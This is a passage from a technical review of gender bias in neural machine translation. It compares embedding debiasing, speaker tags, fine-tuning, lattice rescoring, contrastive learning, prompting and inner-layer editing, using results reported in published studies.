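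Only coreference resolution with word2vec vectors had a clear, though moderate, positive correlation. Coreference resolution with fastText had none. For English hate speech detection, recall had a positive correlation when Attract-Repel had changed the vectors but a negative one when the text had changed, so it had no overall relation. Gender bias in Spanish hate speech detection had no positive correlation in any setting.

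Part of the problem was the choice of test words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with words taken from the tasks themselves. The correlations were then moderate to high for coreference resolution but remained weak or absent for hate speech. Even when WEAT was zero, the coreference systems scored about 10 F1 points higher on pro-stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones, so a system can produce stereotyped output from embeddings that show no bias on the usual test.

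Orgad and colleagues found a similar difference between tasks. In coreference resolution, the ease of reading gender from the vectors accounted for 82% of the variation in the gap between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, while a version of WEAT for language models accounted for only 25%. In occupation prediction, the ease of reading gender accounted for 5% of the variation in the bias measure shown in the table, or 30% after retraining. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the correlation tests for one of these tasks but measured gender in the vectors on a different dataset. With that change, the ease of reading gender accounted for only 2.5% of the variation.

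The vectors can influence translations even if the correlation is weak. In *The Birth of Bias* (2022), changing the bias in a small language model's input embeddings also changed the bias in the model's later behavior. In the Hebrew experiment with OPUS-MT, editing the vectors alone changed 184 of 1,584 translations. The direction of the effect is harder to predict. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, 2019) reports that standard debiasing made an occupation classifier more biased because the edited vectors conveyed gender with less noise.

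None of these correlations come from translation. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues studied only classification, and they acknowledge that systems that generate text might behave differently. They also left out hard debiasing and GN-GloVe because they expected these methods, which leave the clusters of stereotyped words in place, to change WEAT scores without changing the output. But Zhao and colleagues found that hard debiasing halved the gap in coreference resolution.

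A loose link between bias in the embeddings and stereotyped translations is plausible but untested. Testing it would require several translation models whose embeddings differ only in how biased they are.

### The masculine default

Hard debiasing tries to remove the difference in gender association between "mechanic" and "housekeeper". It does not correct a general bias toward masculine forms, which affects both words.

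*Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) measured this preference in three English–Italian models, including OPUS-MT. The last column below shows minimal pair accuracy, the stricter measure, which requires a model to get both the "he" and "she" versions of a sentence right.

| Model | "He", job associated with men | "He", job associated with women | "She", job associated with women | "She", job associated with men | Both sentences right |
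|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 77.3% | 59.1% | 34.1% | 9.2% | 6.1% |
| NLLB-200 | 87.4% | 70.4% | 62.5% | 24.2% | 30.2% |
| mBART | 92.2% | 71.9% | 61.0% | 35.9% | 38.5% |

The two middle columns of gender accuracy cover the same jobs, such as housekeeper and librarian. All three models did worse on these jobs with "she" than with "he". Stereotypes alone would produce the opposite result, so they can't be the only problem. For OPUS-MT, the average gap between men and women is about 47 points, while the gap between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences is about 22.

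The formula used for "amiga" and "amigo" in the 2019 experiment shows why debiasing leaves this problem in place. With a separate term for the pronoun, it becomes

P(feminine) / P(masculine) = e^(m + s + p)

where m is the general preference, s the stereotype of the job and p the effect of the pronoun. Suppose m is −2, and "she" adds 0.5. If s is 1 for a housekeeper and −1 for a mechanic, the ratios are 0.61 and 0.08, so the model makes both of them men. Perfect debiasing would set s to zero and change both ratios to 0.22. The stereotype would be gone, but the model would still make both of them men, and it would be less likely than before to get the housekeeper right.

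OPUS-MT also made little use of the pronoun. Its accuracy was 55.7% on pro-stereotypical sentences and 34.2% on anti-stereotypical ones, and it got both sentences right in 6.1% of pairs. It therefore got exactly one sentence right in about 78% of pairs (55.7 + 34.2 − 2 × 6.1), as would happen if a model gave the job the same gender regardless of the pronoun. Most of the tests on finished models used the OPUS-MT family, so the debiasing may have removed stereotypes from models that used little other information about gender. OPUS-MT's gender accuracy is often higher in other target languages, so this may be less true there.

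Manna and colleagues examined the encoder's attention heads, the parts of each layer that pass information between words, to see where the pronoun enters the calculation. In OPUS-MT, a single head in an early layer stood out for connecting the job to the pronoun. The two more accurate models had several such heads in deeper layers. As the researchers point out, this is only a correlation, and it gives little evidence of what causes the errors.

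*From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* provides causal evidence from newer language models tuned for translation. The researchers took sentences that a model had translated correctly, switched off the attention heads that attended most to the pronoun, and checked whether the model still preferred the right article. In Italian, switching off 4 of TowerInstruct's 1,024 heads changed the preferred article from feminine to masculine in 74.3% of sentences about women, and from masculine to feminine in 9.5% of sentences about men. For TowerPlus, a stronger model, the figures were 27.2% and 0.6% with 7 of 672 heads switched off. Switching off randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

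So when less information from the pronoun reaches the article, these models tend to default to the masculine. That information passes through layers above the embedding table, so debiasing the table can't repair its route. The experiment does not show where the masculine default is stored.

A model can translate gender correctly when it is stated and still default to the masculine when it isn't. In Spanish, TowerPlus translated both sentences correctly in 87.0% of pairs, but when "they" replaced the pronoun, it used the masculine 92.8% of the time.

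### Rare feminine forms

The masculine default may come largely from how often masculine forms appear in the training text. Eluz and colleagues counted German job titles in a sample of the text used to train OPUS-MT and found about 9.6 masculine forms for each feminine one. A model that chose between them by frequency alone would use the feminine about 9% of the time, which corresponds to an m of about −2.3 in the formula above. Some of the masculine forms probably refer to mixed groups or to people in general, but they still make the model more likely to choose the masculine.

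Splitting feminine forms into more pieces seems to matter less, since it had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for word frequency (p = 0.39 to 0.78). However, with only 45 to 67 word pairs per language, they could have missed a small effect.

They also tried to change the outcome directly. They added the job titles to the vocabulary as whole words, then trained only the embedding layer on sentences such as "She is the doctor", with equal numbers of men and women. The table shows the results before and after, with gaps in F1 points.

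| Target language | Gender accuracy | Gap between men and women | Gap between pro- and anti-stereotypical | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 62.2% → 67.8% | 9.6 → 1.1 | 12.5 → 21.7 | 31.4 → 29.1 |
| Spanish | 56.3% → 58.0% | 16.4 → 14.0 | 16.7 → 18.2 | 42.8 → 38.3 |
| Hebrew | 52.1% → 52.4% | 12.3 → 10.4 | 40.4 → 40.7 | 36.0 → 35.1 |

In German, the masculine default almost disappeared while the stereotype gap grew by 9 points, so the two can change independently. Without the added words, BLEU stayed about the same, but the stereotype gap still grew in German and Spanish.

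This experiment also shows that the embedding layer can strongly influence the default. But the experiment changed the vectors by training them on balanced sentences rather than by deleting a gender direction.

Training data can't fully explain stereotyped translations, because models trained on the same text can differ widely. Costa-jussà, Escolano and colleagues (2020), in *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, compared a model that shares one encoder and decoder among five languages with a model that has a separate encoder and decoder for each language. For English–Spanish, gender accuracy was 44.8% for the shared model and 57.9% for the separate one. Their BLEU scores were 29.8 and 30.0. Although it was more accurate, the separate model had a larger stereotype gap, at 21.5 points compared with 6.8.

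The researchers also tried to predict the person's gender from the encoder's final vector for the word "the". Any gender information in that vector must come from the rest of the sentence. Models whose vectors contained more gender information were generally more accurate. At this stage the model needs that information to translate "her" correctly, so a method that erased it would probably make translations worse.

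### Whom "her" refers to

Removing the gender stereotype from the embedding of "doctor" doesn't enable a translation system to connect "her" with the doctor in "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation."

Yehudai, Cattan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Improving the Coreference Capabilities of Machine Translation Models*, tested this ability with sentences about objects, which don't involve stereotypes about people. One is "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too small." In French, "trophy" is masculine and "suitcase" is feminine, so the gender of the French pronoun shows which noun the system linked to "it". The best translation model used a pronoun that agreed with the right noun in 46.2% of sentences, averaged over German, French and Russian. The best English coreference resolution program identified the right noun in 60.8%.

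This gap overstates the difference in ability. In French, OPUS-MT avoided the choice in 31% of translations by using a neutral expression such as "cela" (that), which counted as an error even if a reader would understand it.

On WinoMT, coreference programs found the right person in 76.6% to 83.7% of sentences, but OPUS-MT made the pronoun and the job agree in only 49.8% to 68.2%, depending on the language. Stereotypes and the masculine default could also be responsible for the mismatches.

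Yehudai and colleagues then trained OPUS-MT further on sentences with gendered pronouns. This raised gender accuracy on WinoMT by an average of 4.0 percentage points across six languages. In another version, a coreference program also marked which noun the pronoun referred to. The markers added only 0.6 points on average, and their effect ranged from a gain of 3.5 in German to a loss of 4.1 in Arabic.

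The markers helped less than would be expected if the main problem were working out whom "her" refers to. Some markers were wrong, but even with correct ones, the job and the pronoun agreed in only 59.6% to 80.6% of translations. The model may also not have learned to use the markers well.

Translation models do struggle with coreference, but they also make stereotyped errors in sentences with almost no coreference to resolve. For example, "My sister is a physician" mentions only one person besides the speaker, yet the English–Spanish model of Renduchintala and colleagues got the gender right in fewer than half of anti-stereotypical sentences like this one.

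### An experiment to separate the causes

One experiment could test most of these explanations together. Researchers would train the same translation model with ordinary and with debiased starting vectors. They would freeze the vectors in half of the runs and let training change them in the other half. Each version would need several runs, because chance differences were a problem in the 2019 study. Because freezing can affect quality by itself, they would compare the frozen debiased vectors with the frozen ordinary ones.

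The test sentences would vary the job, the pronoun ("he", "she" or "they") and the number of people mentioned. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result with debiased vectors |
|---|---|
| Training restores bias in the vectors | Gender becomes easier to read from the trainable vectors over time, and their translations are more stereotyped than those from frozen vectors |
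| Later layers learn the stereotypes | Translations become stereotyped even when the vectors are frozen |
| The model has a masculine default | Mechanics and housekeepers get similar treatment, but both are usually men when the pronoun is "they" |
| Feminine forms are too rare | Errors are most common for jobs with the rarest feminine forms, and balanced training text reduces them |
| The model can't connect the pronoun with the job | Most errors disappear when the sentence mentions only one person |

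Several of these results could occur together. Researchers could also use activation patching, which Manna and colleagues suggest as a next step, to find where a stereotype enters the calculation. They would translate the same sentence once with "mechanic" and once with "housekeeper", then copy the intermediate vectors from one run into the other, one layer at a time. The layer at which the copied vectors change the translation's gender would show where the stereotype has its effect.

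## Do other methods reduce gender bias with less cost to quality?

Other methods can reduce gender bias with less loss of quality, at least when the source states the person's gender. Editing the embeddings of trained OPUS-MT models raised accuracy on anti-stereotypical sentences by about 6 percentage points at best. Brief retraining of a whole model has raised German gender accuracy on WinoMT by 14 to 27 points, with a loss of half a BLEU point or less. These methods mostly train the model to use the gender in the source, whereas embedding debiasing removes gender from the vectors. Few of the studies tested sentences that leave gender open, so much less is known about the masculine default.

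### Telling the system the speaker's gender

"I am happy" becomes "Je suis heureux" in French if the speaker is a man and "Je suis heureuse" if she is a woman. The English sentence doesn't contain the speaker's gender, so no change to the embeddings can recover it. In *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation*, Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way (2019) supplied it by putting a gender tag in front of every English sentence, as in "FEMALE Madam President, as a...".

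The text came from the European Parliament, whose records show who is speaking. Women spoke about a third of the sentences. For each of ten target languages, the researchers trained one system with tags and one without.

The tags raised BLEU by 1.44 points in French, from 37.82 to 39.26. In the other nine languages, the changes ranged from −0.47 in Finnish to +0.31 in Danish, with an average of −0.03. The changes don't closely match whether a language's adjectives agree with the speaker's gender. The score fell by 0.19 in Spanish, which has this agreement, and rose in Danish, which doesn't.

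Better agreement probably explains only part of the French gain. By the earlier estimate for a news test, a gain of 1.44 points on 2,000 sentences would require roughly 180 corrected words even in the best case. Vanmassenhove and colleagues point out that few sentences in these debates use "I". The tags also helped almost as much on sentences by men (1.13 points) as on sentences by women (1.22), although a system with a masculine default should already use the correct gender for most men. The gain was clearly larger for women only on sentences with "I", at 1.25 points compared with 0.66 for men.

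The researchers attribute much of the rest to word choice. In one example, the tagged system wrote "J'ai plusieurs remarques" (I have several remarks), matching the reference, while the other system wrote "J'ai un nombre de commentaires". They also found that "crois" (believe) ranked 303rd among the men's most frequent words and 373rd among the women's, while "pense" (think) ranked about the same for both. They connect this with research suggesting that women speak less assertively. A system that learned this pattern could translate the same English sentence less assertively for a woman, which might raise BLEU but would add a stereotype.

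Vanmassenhove and colleagues did not report gender accuracy, so the size of the improvement in agreement is unknown. Tags also require someone to know the speaker's gender, and *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* notes that this information can be costly to obtain. Saunders and Byrne (2020) point out in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* that one tag can't describe two people of different genders.

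### Retraining on 388 sentences

Saunders and Byrne fine-tuned trained Transformers on 388 sentences such as "The engineer finished her work." The sentences covered 194 professions, each once with "his" and once with "her", and Saunders and Byrne checked the translations by hand. The fine-tuning took minutes on one graphics processor.

The drawback is that a model trained on such a narrow set starts to forget how to translate other text. The researchers tested two remedies. One is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty to the training loss L:

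L′ = L + λ Σ F_j (θ_j − θ_j^old)²

Here θ_j is one of the model's weights, θ_j^old is its value before retraining, and F_j estimates how much general translation depends on it. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty for changing a weight with F_j = 100 is 100 times the penalty for changing one with F_j = 1 by the same amount, so retraining mostly changes weights that matter less for general translation.

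The other remedy, lattice rescoring, uses the retrained model only to choose genders:

1. The original model translates the sentence. For "the doctor", it might write "der Arzt".
2. A program adds the other gender forms of each word, which allows "die Ärztin" as well as incorrect mixtures such as "die Arzt".
3. The retrained model picks the most probable version.

The table shows gender accuracy on WinoMT, followed by BLEU on a general test set:

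| System | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.1%, 42.7 | 49.6%, 27.8 | 51.3%, 23.8 |
| Brief retraining | 78.3%, 40.8 | 68.6%, 26.7 | 65.7%, 22.9 |
| Longer retraining | 85.3%, 36.5 | 72.4%, 25.3 | 72.6%, 22.5 |
| Retraining with EWC | 74.2%, 42.2 | 67.8%, 27.2 | 65.2%, 23.3 |
| Rescoring with the briefly retrained model | 74.5%, 42.7 | 64.2%, 27.8 | 58.4%, 23.9 |
| Rescoring with the longer-trained model | 81.7%, 42.5 | 68.4%, 27.7 | 63.8%, 23.6 |

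Longer retraining gave the highest accuracy but cost 6.2 BLEU points in German. EWC limited the loss to about half a point, and rescoring to 0.2 at most. (The gain of "up to 30%" that the paper's introduction reports is relative. It refers to the Spanish rise from 49.6% to 64.2%, which is 14.6 percentage points.)

Rescoring can change only the gender of words and leaves the rest of the translation alone. This is better evidence that it is harmless than BLEU scores, which hardly change when the gender of words does. For the same reason, rescoring can't help if the original model used the wrong noun. Saunders and Byrne think this is why it helped less in Hebrew, where they had only 185,000 sentence pairs to train the original model.

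Rescoring also works on systems a researcher can't retrain. Applied to the output of the four commercial systems Stanovsky and colleagues had tested, it raised German accuracy from 48.6–74.1% to 78.4–82.0%. For Microsoft's German translations, the gap between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences shrank from 30.2 points to 4.0.

Many of the 194 professions also appear in WinoMT, so the gains could come partly from learning those words. When the researchers repeated the brief retraining without them, accuracy still reached 71.2% in German, 64.1% in Spanish and 56.5% in Hebrew. This preserved about 60%, 75% and 35% of the original gains, so the method does more than teach the model those words, though less so in Hebrew.

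A more serious limitation is that each training sentence mentions only one person. A model could learn to give everyone in a sentence the gender of the pronoun. It would make both the doctor and the nurse women in "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". WinoMT scores only the doctor, so it would mark this translation correct. Saunders and Byrne don't report which gender their models gave the second person.

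They also tried a larger and more natural training set, made by swapping the genders in real English sentences and having the original model translate the swapped sentences. Training on the original and swapped sentences together raised accuracy by 3.9 points in German and 3.2 in Spanish, but lowered it by 3.0 in Hebrew. A likely reason for the poor result is that the biased model generated half of the translations it was then trained on.

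### Balanced biographies

Costa-jussà and de Jorge (2020), in *Fine-tuning Neural Machine Translation on Gender-Balanced Datasets*, avoided this problem by using human-written text. They collected Wikipedia biographies in English and Spanish and discarded sentences about men until both genders had the same number, about 27,000 each. They then used these sentences to fine-tune a model trained on 2 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament.

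For comparison, they also trained a model on the parliamentary text and the biographies together from the start. The results for translation into Spanish were:

| System | BLEU | Gender accuracy, all of WinoMT | Pro-stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary text only | 26.87 | 46.6% | 53.5% | 44.3% |
| Both texts from the start | 28.37 | 47.3% | 56.2% | 39.0% |
| Retrained on biographies | 27.51 | 48.3% | 59.3% | 43.1% |
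| Retrained on biographies and 30% of the parliamentary text | 28.76 | 48.8% | 58.9% | 44.3% |
| Retrained on all of both texts | 28.68 | 49.8% | 66.3% | 44.5% |

The best BLEU score is 1.89 points higher than the first model's, but including the biographies in the training text from the start also gives a gain of 1.50 points. The remaining 0.39 may be unrelated to gender, because the researchers also raised dropout, a setting that reduces overfitting, from 0.1 to 0.3 for the retraining. Their main reported gain of up to 2 BLEU points is for translation into English, which marks gender much less than Spanish does.

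Compared with the first model, the most accurate system improved by 12.8 points on pro-stereotypical sentences but by only 0.2 on anti-stereotypical ones, so the gap between the two grew from 9.2 points to 21.8. Text with equal numbers of men and women can still contain mostly male engineers and mostly female dancers, and a model trained on it may learn these associations. Costa-jussà and de Jorge acknowledge that the professions would need balancing too.

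The study also lacks a control that isolates the effect of balance, such as an equally large sample of biographies with the original proportion of men.

### Adding stated gender to the encoder's vectors

In *Target-Agnostic Gender-Aware Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Bias in Multilingual Machine Translation*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2023) presented GACL, a method that retrains a model so that the vector for a word like "doctor" contains more information about the gender stated elsewhere in the sentence. This is almost the opposite of embedding debiasing. They reasoned that the model mistranslates "doctor" because its vector contains too little of this information.

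They selected training sentences with either male or female words, but not both, and used equal numbers of each. GACL averages the encoder's output vectors over a whole sentence to get one vector h. It then compares h with the vectors of other sentences, using the loss

L_GC = −Σ log [e^(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / Σ e^(sim(h, h*)/τ)]

The outer sum runs over sentences h⁺ of the same gender, and the sum in the denominator runs over sentences h* of both genders. The function sim is cosine similarity, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Minimizing the loss draws sentences of the same gender together and pushes sentences of different genders apart.

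Suppose τ is 0.1 and there is one other sentence of each gender. If both have a similarity of 0.9 to h, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the similarity of the opposite-gender sentence falls to 0.7, the loss drops to about 0.13.

To protect general quality, the full loss also includes the ordinary translation loss and a term that keeps the model's output close to the original model's. Lee and colleagues retrained the multilingual model SMaLL-100 on English–German and compared GACL with three earlier methods on the same model. One of these, GFST, uses machine-translated text filtered for the right gender.

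| Retraining | WinoMT, German | WinoMT, other languages | MT-GenEval, German | spBLEU, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 45.0% | 54.7% | 36.0 |
| Gender-balanced ordinary text | 72.9% | 49.7% | 56.7% | 35.4 |
| GFST | 59.9% | 46.2% | 57.3% | 35.5 |
| The 388 sentences | 78.0% | 52.7% | 58.7% | 35.8 |
| GACL | 84.7% | 65.5% | 67.7% | 36.0 |

GACL did best on every gender test without lowering spBLEU, the version of BLEU that counts pieces of words. It also helped most in languages that the retraining did not include.

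MT-GenEval uses more realistic sentences than WinoMT. In this strict version of the test, a translation passes only if it contains words of the right gender and none of the wrong one. The 388 sentences raised accuracy by 20.6 points on WinoMT but only 4.0 on MT-GenEval, and GACL raised it by 27.3 points on WinoMT and 13.0 on MT-GenEval. Gains on WinoMT therefore probably overstate how much these methods improve ordinary translations.

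GACL had similar effects on two larger models. Averaged over ten languages, WinoMT accuracy rose from 49.7% to 71.4% for M2M-100 and from 61.7% to 78.2% for NLLB-200, while spBLEU fell by about half a point. For NLLB-200, the performance gap between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences shrank from 24.5 points to 6.1.

Across 40 occupations, GACL also increased the average distance between the encoder's vectors for the same occupation in pairs of sentences such as "He is a mechanic" and "She is a mechanic", from 0.19 to 0.59. When a clustering program sorted the vectors into two groups, the groups matched the pronoun well after GACL but not before. They did not match the occupations' stereotypes in either case. This suggests that the model improved because its vectors contained more gender information from the context, which supports the doubts about methods that erase gender.

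Retraining on English–Turkish also raised accuracy in all ten languages, although Turkish has no grammatical gender. Accuracy was on average only 3.6 points lower than with German. The Turkish translations contained almost no gendered words to copy, so the improvement must have come largely from how the encoder represents the English.

GACL's training data, like the 388 sentences, assign one gender to each sentence, so the model could learn the same shortcut of giving everyone in a sentence the pronoun's gender. Lee and colleagues also left out sentences that leave gender open.

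### Gender in translations by large language models

Much translation work has moved to large language models, and standard tuning for translation has improved their use of gender without any debiasing. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* compares two general-purpose models with three versions tuned for translation. The ranges below cover Italian, Spanish, French and German:

| Model | Built on | Both the "he" and "she" sentences right | Masculine when gender is open |
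|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | – | 12.9–20.4% | 81.4–87.3% |
| TowerInstruct | Llama 2 | 33.3–46.5% | 73.3–77.7% |
| Gemma 2 | – | 10.2–23.9% | 83.7–87.4% |
| GemmaX2 | Gemma 2 | 43.2–72.2% | 69.1–78.1% |
| TowerPlus | Gemma 2 | 64.3–87.0% | 89.1–92.8% |

TowerPlus is by far the best at following the pronoun, but it has the strongest masculine default. GemmaX2 started from the same model, and its masculine default is weaker than that model's.

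The type of tuning also matters. Manna and colleagues compared Llama 2 with TowerBase, an intermediate version trained on more text, including translations, but not yet tuned to follow translation instructions. TowerBase gave more weight to the pronoun than Llama 2 did, but got both sentences right slightly less often (12.3% compared with 13.1%). Results improved after instruction tuning, which produced TowerInstruct. Accuracy for women rose from 23.3% in Llama 2 to 52.0% in TowerInstruct, but accuracy for men fell from 80.8% to 72.9%, so part of the change was a shift toward feminine forms.

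Better translation models don't necessarily stereotype less. Lee and colleagues tested seven multilingual models. Those with better general translation scores had higher gender accuracy (a correlation of 0.98), but also larger gaps between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences (0.91). A weak model that uses masculine forms for nearly everyone has low accuracy and a small gap. As it improves, it may first learn to produce feminine forms for the jobs where they are common. GPT-3.5 had an accuracy of 54.3% and a gap of 25.0 points.

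Two studies from March 2026 confirm the masculine default in other settings. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* reports that language models and dedicated translation systems consistently preferred masculine forms when translating Basque occupations into Spanish and French. When translating into Basque, some models translated sentences about men slightly better than sentences about women. Rescigno and colleagues found the same default in English–Italian translations by language models and warn that such translations could end up in the training text of later models.

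### Asking for the right gender

With a language model that follows instructions, a prompt can partly replace a gender tag or a retraining set. *The power of Prompts* (2024) describes a prompt containing invented examples in the style of WinoMT and the phrase "Proceed step by step". The prompt raised a model's WinoMT score by 12.4 points in Catalan and 11.7 in Spanish, but slightly lowered its general translation scores. The researchers chose this prompt because it did best on WinoMT, which gives it an advantage on that test, but bias also fell on two other test sets.

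Further training can destroy a model's ability to follow such instructions. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on a million Spanish–English sentence pairs. They then asked it to translate sentences using the opposite gender from the source, to test whether it follows the instruction or uses the gender it would otherwise produce.

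The training raised COMET from 86.0 to 87.0, but the share of Spanish translations with the requested gender fell by more than 30 points, to 17.8%. Adding 800 examples with gender instructions to the training data raised that share to 77.9% and left COMET at 87.0.

Much of this success depended on the exact wording of the prompt. In a version with examples for both gender and formality, the average score for following instructions about gender, formality and length was 67.0. It fell to 33.7 when the training examples used different wording from the test, about the same as with no examples (32.3).

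EWC, which had worked well for Saunders and Byrne, failed here. It preserved most of the model's general abilities, such as mathematics and reasoning, but the average score for following translation instructions fell from 71.1 to 35.3. Scholz and colleagues suggest that translation training constantly changes the weights used to follow these instructions, so the penalty can't keep them from changing. They did not check this by measuring the changes in individual weights.

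### Erasing stereotypes inside a language model

In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) applied the idea behind embedding debiasing to a language model's inner layers. Their method, 2DAMA, is meant to erase stereotypes while keeping factual gender information. For translation, they used ALMA-R, a 13-billion-parameter model built on Llama 2.

The method edits the feed-forward parts of 11 layers in the upper half of the model. These parts process the vector at each position separately, after attention has mixed in information from other words. The steps are:

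1. Give the model prompts that could trigger a stereotype. For example, it has to translate "The nurse is busy" into German, and the next word is either "Der" or "Die". The researchers used 219 professions in 11 sentence patterns.
2. Give it the same patterns with 26 words that have a gender by definition, such as "king" and "queen".
3. In each layer, record the vectors that enter the feed-forward part and calculate which output vectors would make the gendered word most likely.
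4. Find the directions in the layer's output that are related to the stereotypes, and measure how strongly each is related to factual gender as well.
5. Keep a direction if its relation to stereotypes, divided by its relation to factual gender, is below a threshold t. Erase the other directions.
6. Build the erasure into the layer's weights S, so that the model needs no extra step when it translates:

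   S′ = (I − W⁺ P W) S

W is the whitening matrix from LEACE, and P picks out the directions to erase.

Suppose one direction has a strength of 0.02 for stereotypes and 0.80 for factual gender. The ratio is 0.025, which is below t = 0.05, so the method keeps the direction. Another direction has strengths of 0.30 and 0.40, a ratio of 0.75. The method erases this direction with t = 0.05 but keeps it with t = 1.

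The researchers prove that erasing stereotypes would leave factual gender intact if the two lay in perpendicular directions and were otherwise unrelated, but they don't expect real models to meet those conditions. In an English experiment with Llama 2, the edit with t = 0.05 removed about 99% of the covariance with stereotypes, but also between 54% and 69% of the covariance with factual gender.

The table shows the translation results. The gaps are differences in F1, and a negative gap between men and women means the model did better on women.

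| Model | COMET | WinoMT, pro- minus anti-stereotypical | WinoMT, men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English–German** | | | |
| Original | 86.7 | 30.5 | 3.7 |
| LEACE only | 85.3 | 20.5 | 10.0 |
| 2DAMA, t = 0.05 | 85.1 | 22.6 | 3.3 |
| 2DAMA, t = 1 | 85.4 | 22.1 | −10.1 |
| **English–Czech** | | | |
| Original | 89.7 | 26.3 | 2.1 |
| LEACE only | 88.6 | 21.6 | 17.7 |
| 2DAMA, t = 0.05 | 88.5 | 18.0 | 14.6 |
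| 2DAMA, t = 1 | 88.8 | 22.4 | 7.2 |

With t = 0.05, the stereotype gap shrank by about 8 points in both languages. On BUG, a test set of naturally occurring sentences, it fell from 7.8 to 4.4 in German and from 11.7 to 4.5 in Czech. (For what seems to be the same German edit, another table in the paper gives a WinoMT gap of 14.4 instead of 22.6.)

Protecting factual gender helped to treat men and women more equally. With LEACE alone, the gap between them grew in both German and Czech. 2DAMA avoided this in German with t = 0.05, but in Czech the gap still rose from 2.1 to 14.6. There was a similar trade-off in Russian, where edits based on German and Czech prompts reduced the stereotype gap from 10.2 to about 4 but increased the gap between men and women from 25.7 to between 31 and 32.

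Limisiewicz and colleagues report gaps but not gender accuracy, so it's unclear whether 2DAMA made more translations correct or only spread the errors more evenly.

Quality fell more than with most of the other methods. COMET dropped by 1.6 points in German and 1.2 in Czech, while debiasing the embeddings of OPUS-MT models usually changed it by less than 0.1. Translation into English was almost unaffected.

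The choice of factual prompts may also limit 2DAMA. The prompts include words like "king", which are gendered by definition, but no sentences like those in WinoMT, where only a pronoun such as "her" shows that the doctor is a woman. 2DAMA therefore has no direct way to identify and protect the gender that WinoMT measures. A natural next step would be to add sentences like "The doctor finished her work" to the factual prompts.

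### The methods side by side

Most of these results come from different models, languages and tests, so a larger gain is only weak evidence that one method is better than another. In the table below, only rows with the same letter share the same original model and tests. Where a study covered several languages, the table gives one example.

| Method | Target language | Change in gender result | Change in quality | Comparable rows |
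|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing of OPUS-MT embeddings (Staliūnaitė and colleagues) | Spanish | Anti-stereotypical accuracy, 52.1% → 53.0% | COMET −0.04 | None: covers only part of WinoMT |
| Speaker tags (Vanmassenhove and colleagues) | French | Not reported | BLEU +1.44 | None: no gender score |
| Retraining on 388 sentences with EWC (Saunders and Byrne) | Spanish | WinoMT accuracy, 49.6% → 67.8% | BLEU −0.6 | A |
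| Rescoring with the longer-trained model (Saunders and Byrne) | Spanish | WinoMT accuracy, 49.6% → 68.4% | BLEU −0.1 | A |
| Retraining on biographies and parliamentary text (Costa-jussà and de Jorge) | Spanish | WinoMT accuracy, 46.6% → 49.8% | BLEU +1.81, mostly from the added text | None: different original model |
| Retraining on 388 sentences, no EWC (Lee and colleagues) | German | WinoMT accuracy, 57.4% → 78.0% | spBLEU −0.2 | B |
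| GACL (Lee and colleagues) | German | WinoMT accuracy, 57.4% → 84.7% | spBLEU 0.0 | B |
| Prompt with examples (*The power of Prompts*) | Spanish | WinoMT score, +11.7 | Small loss | None: different model |
| Tuning Gemma 2 for translation, TowerPlus (*From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*) | Spanish | Both sentences of a pair right, 20.4% → 87.0% | Not reported | None: stricter gender measure |
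| 2DAMA, t = 0.05 (Limisiewicz and colleagues) | German | WinoMT stereotype gap, 30.5 → 22.6 | COMET −1.6 | None: gap instead of accuracy |
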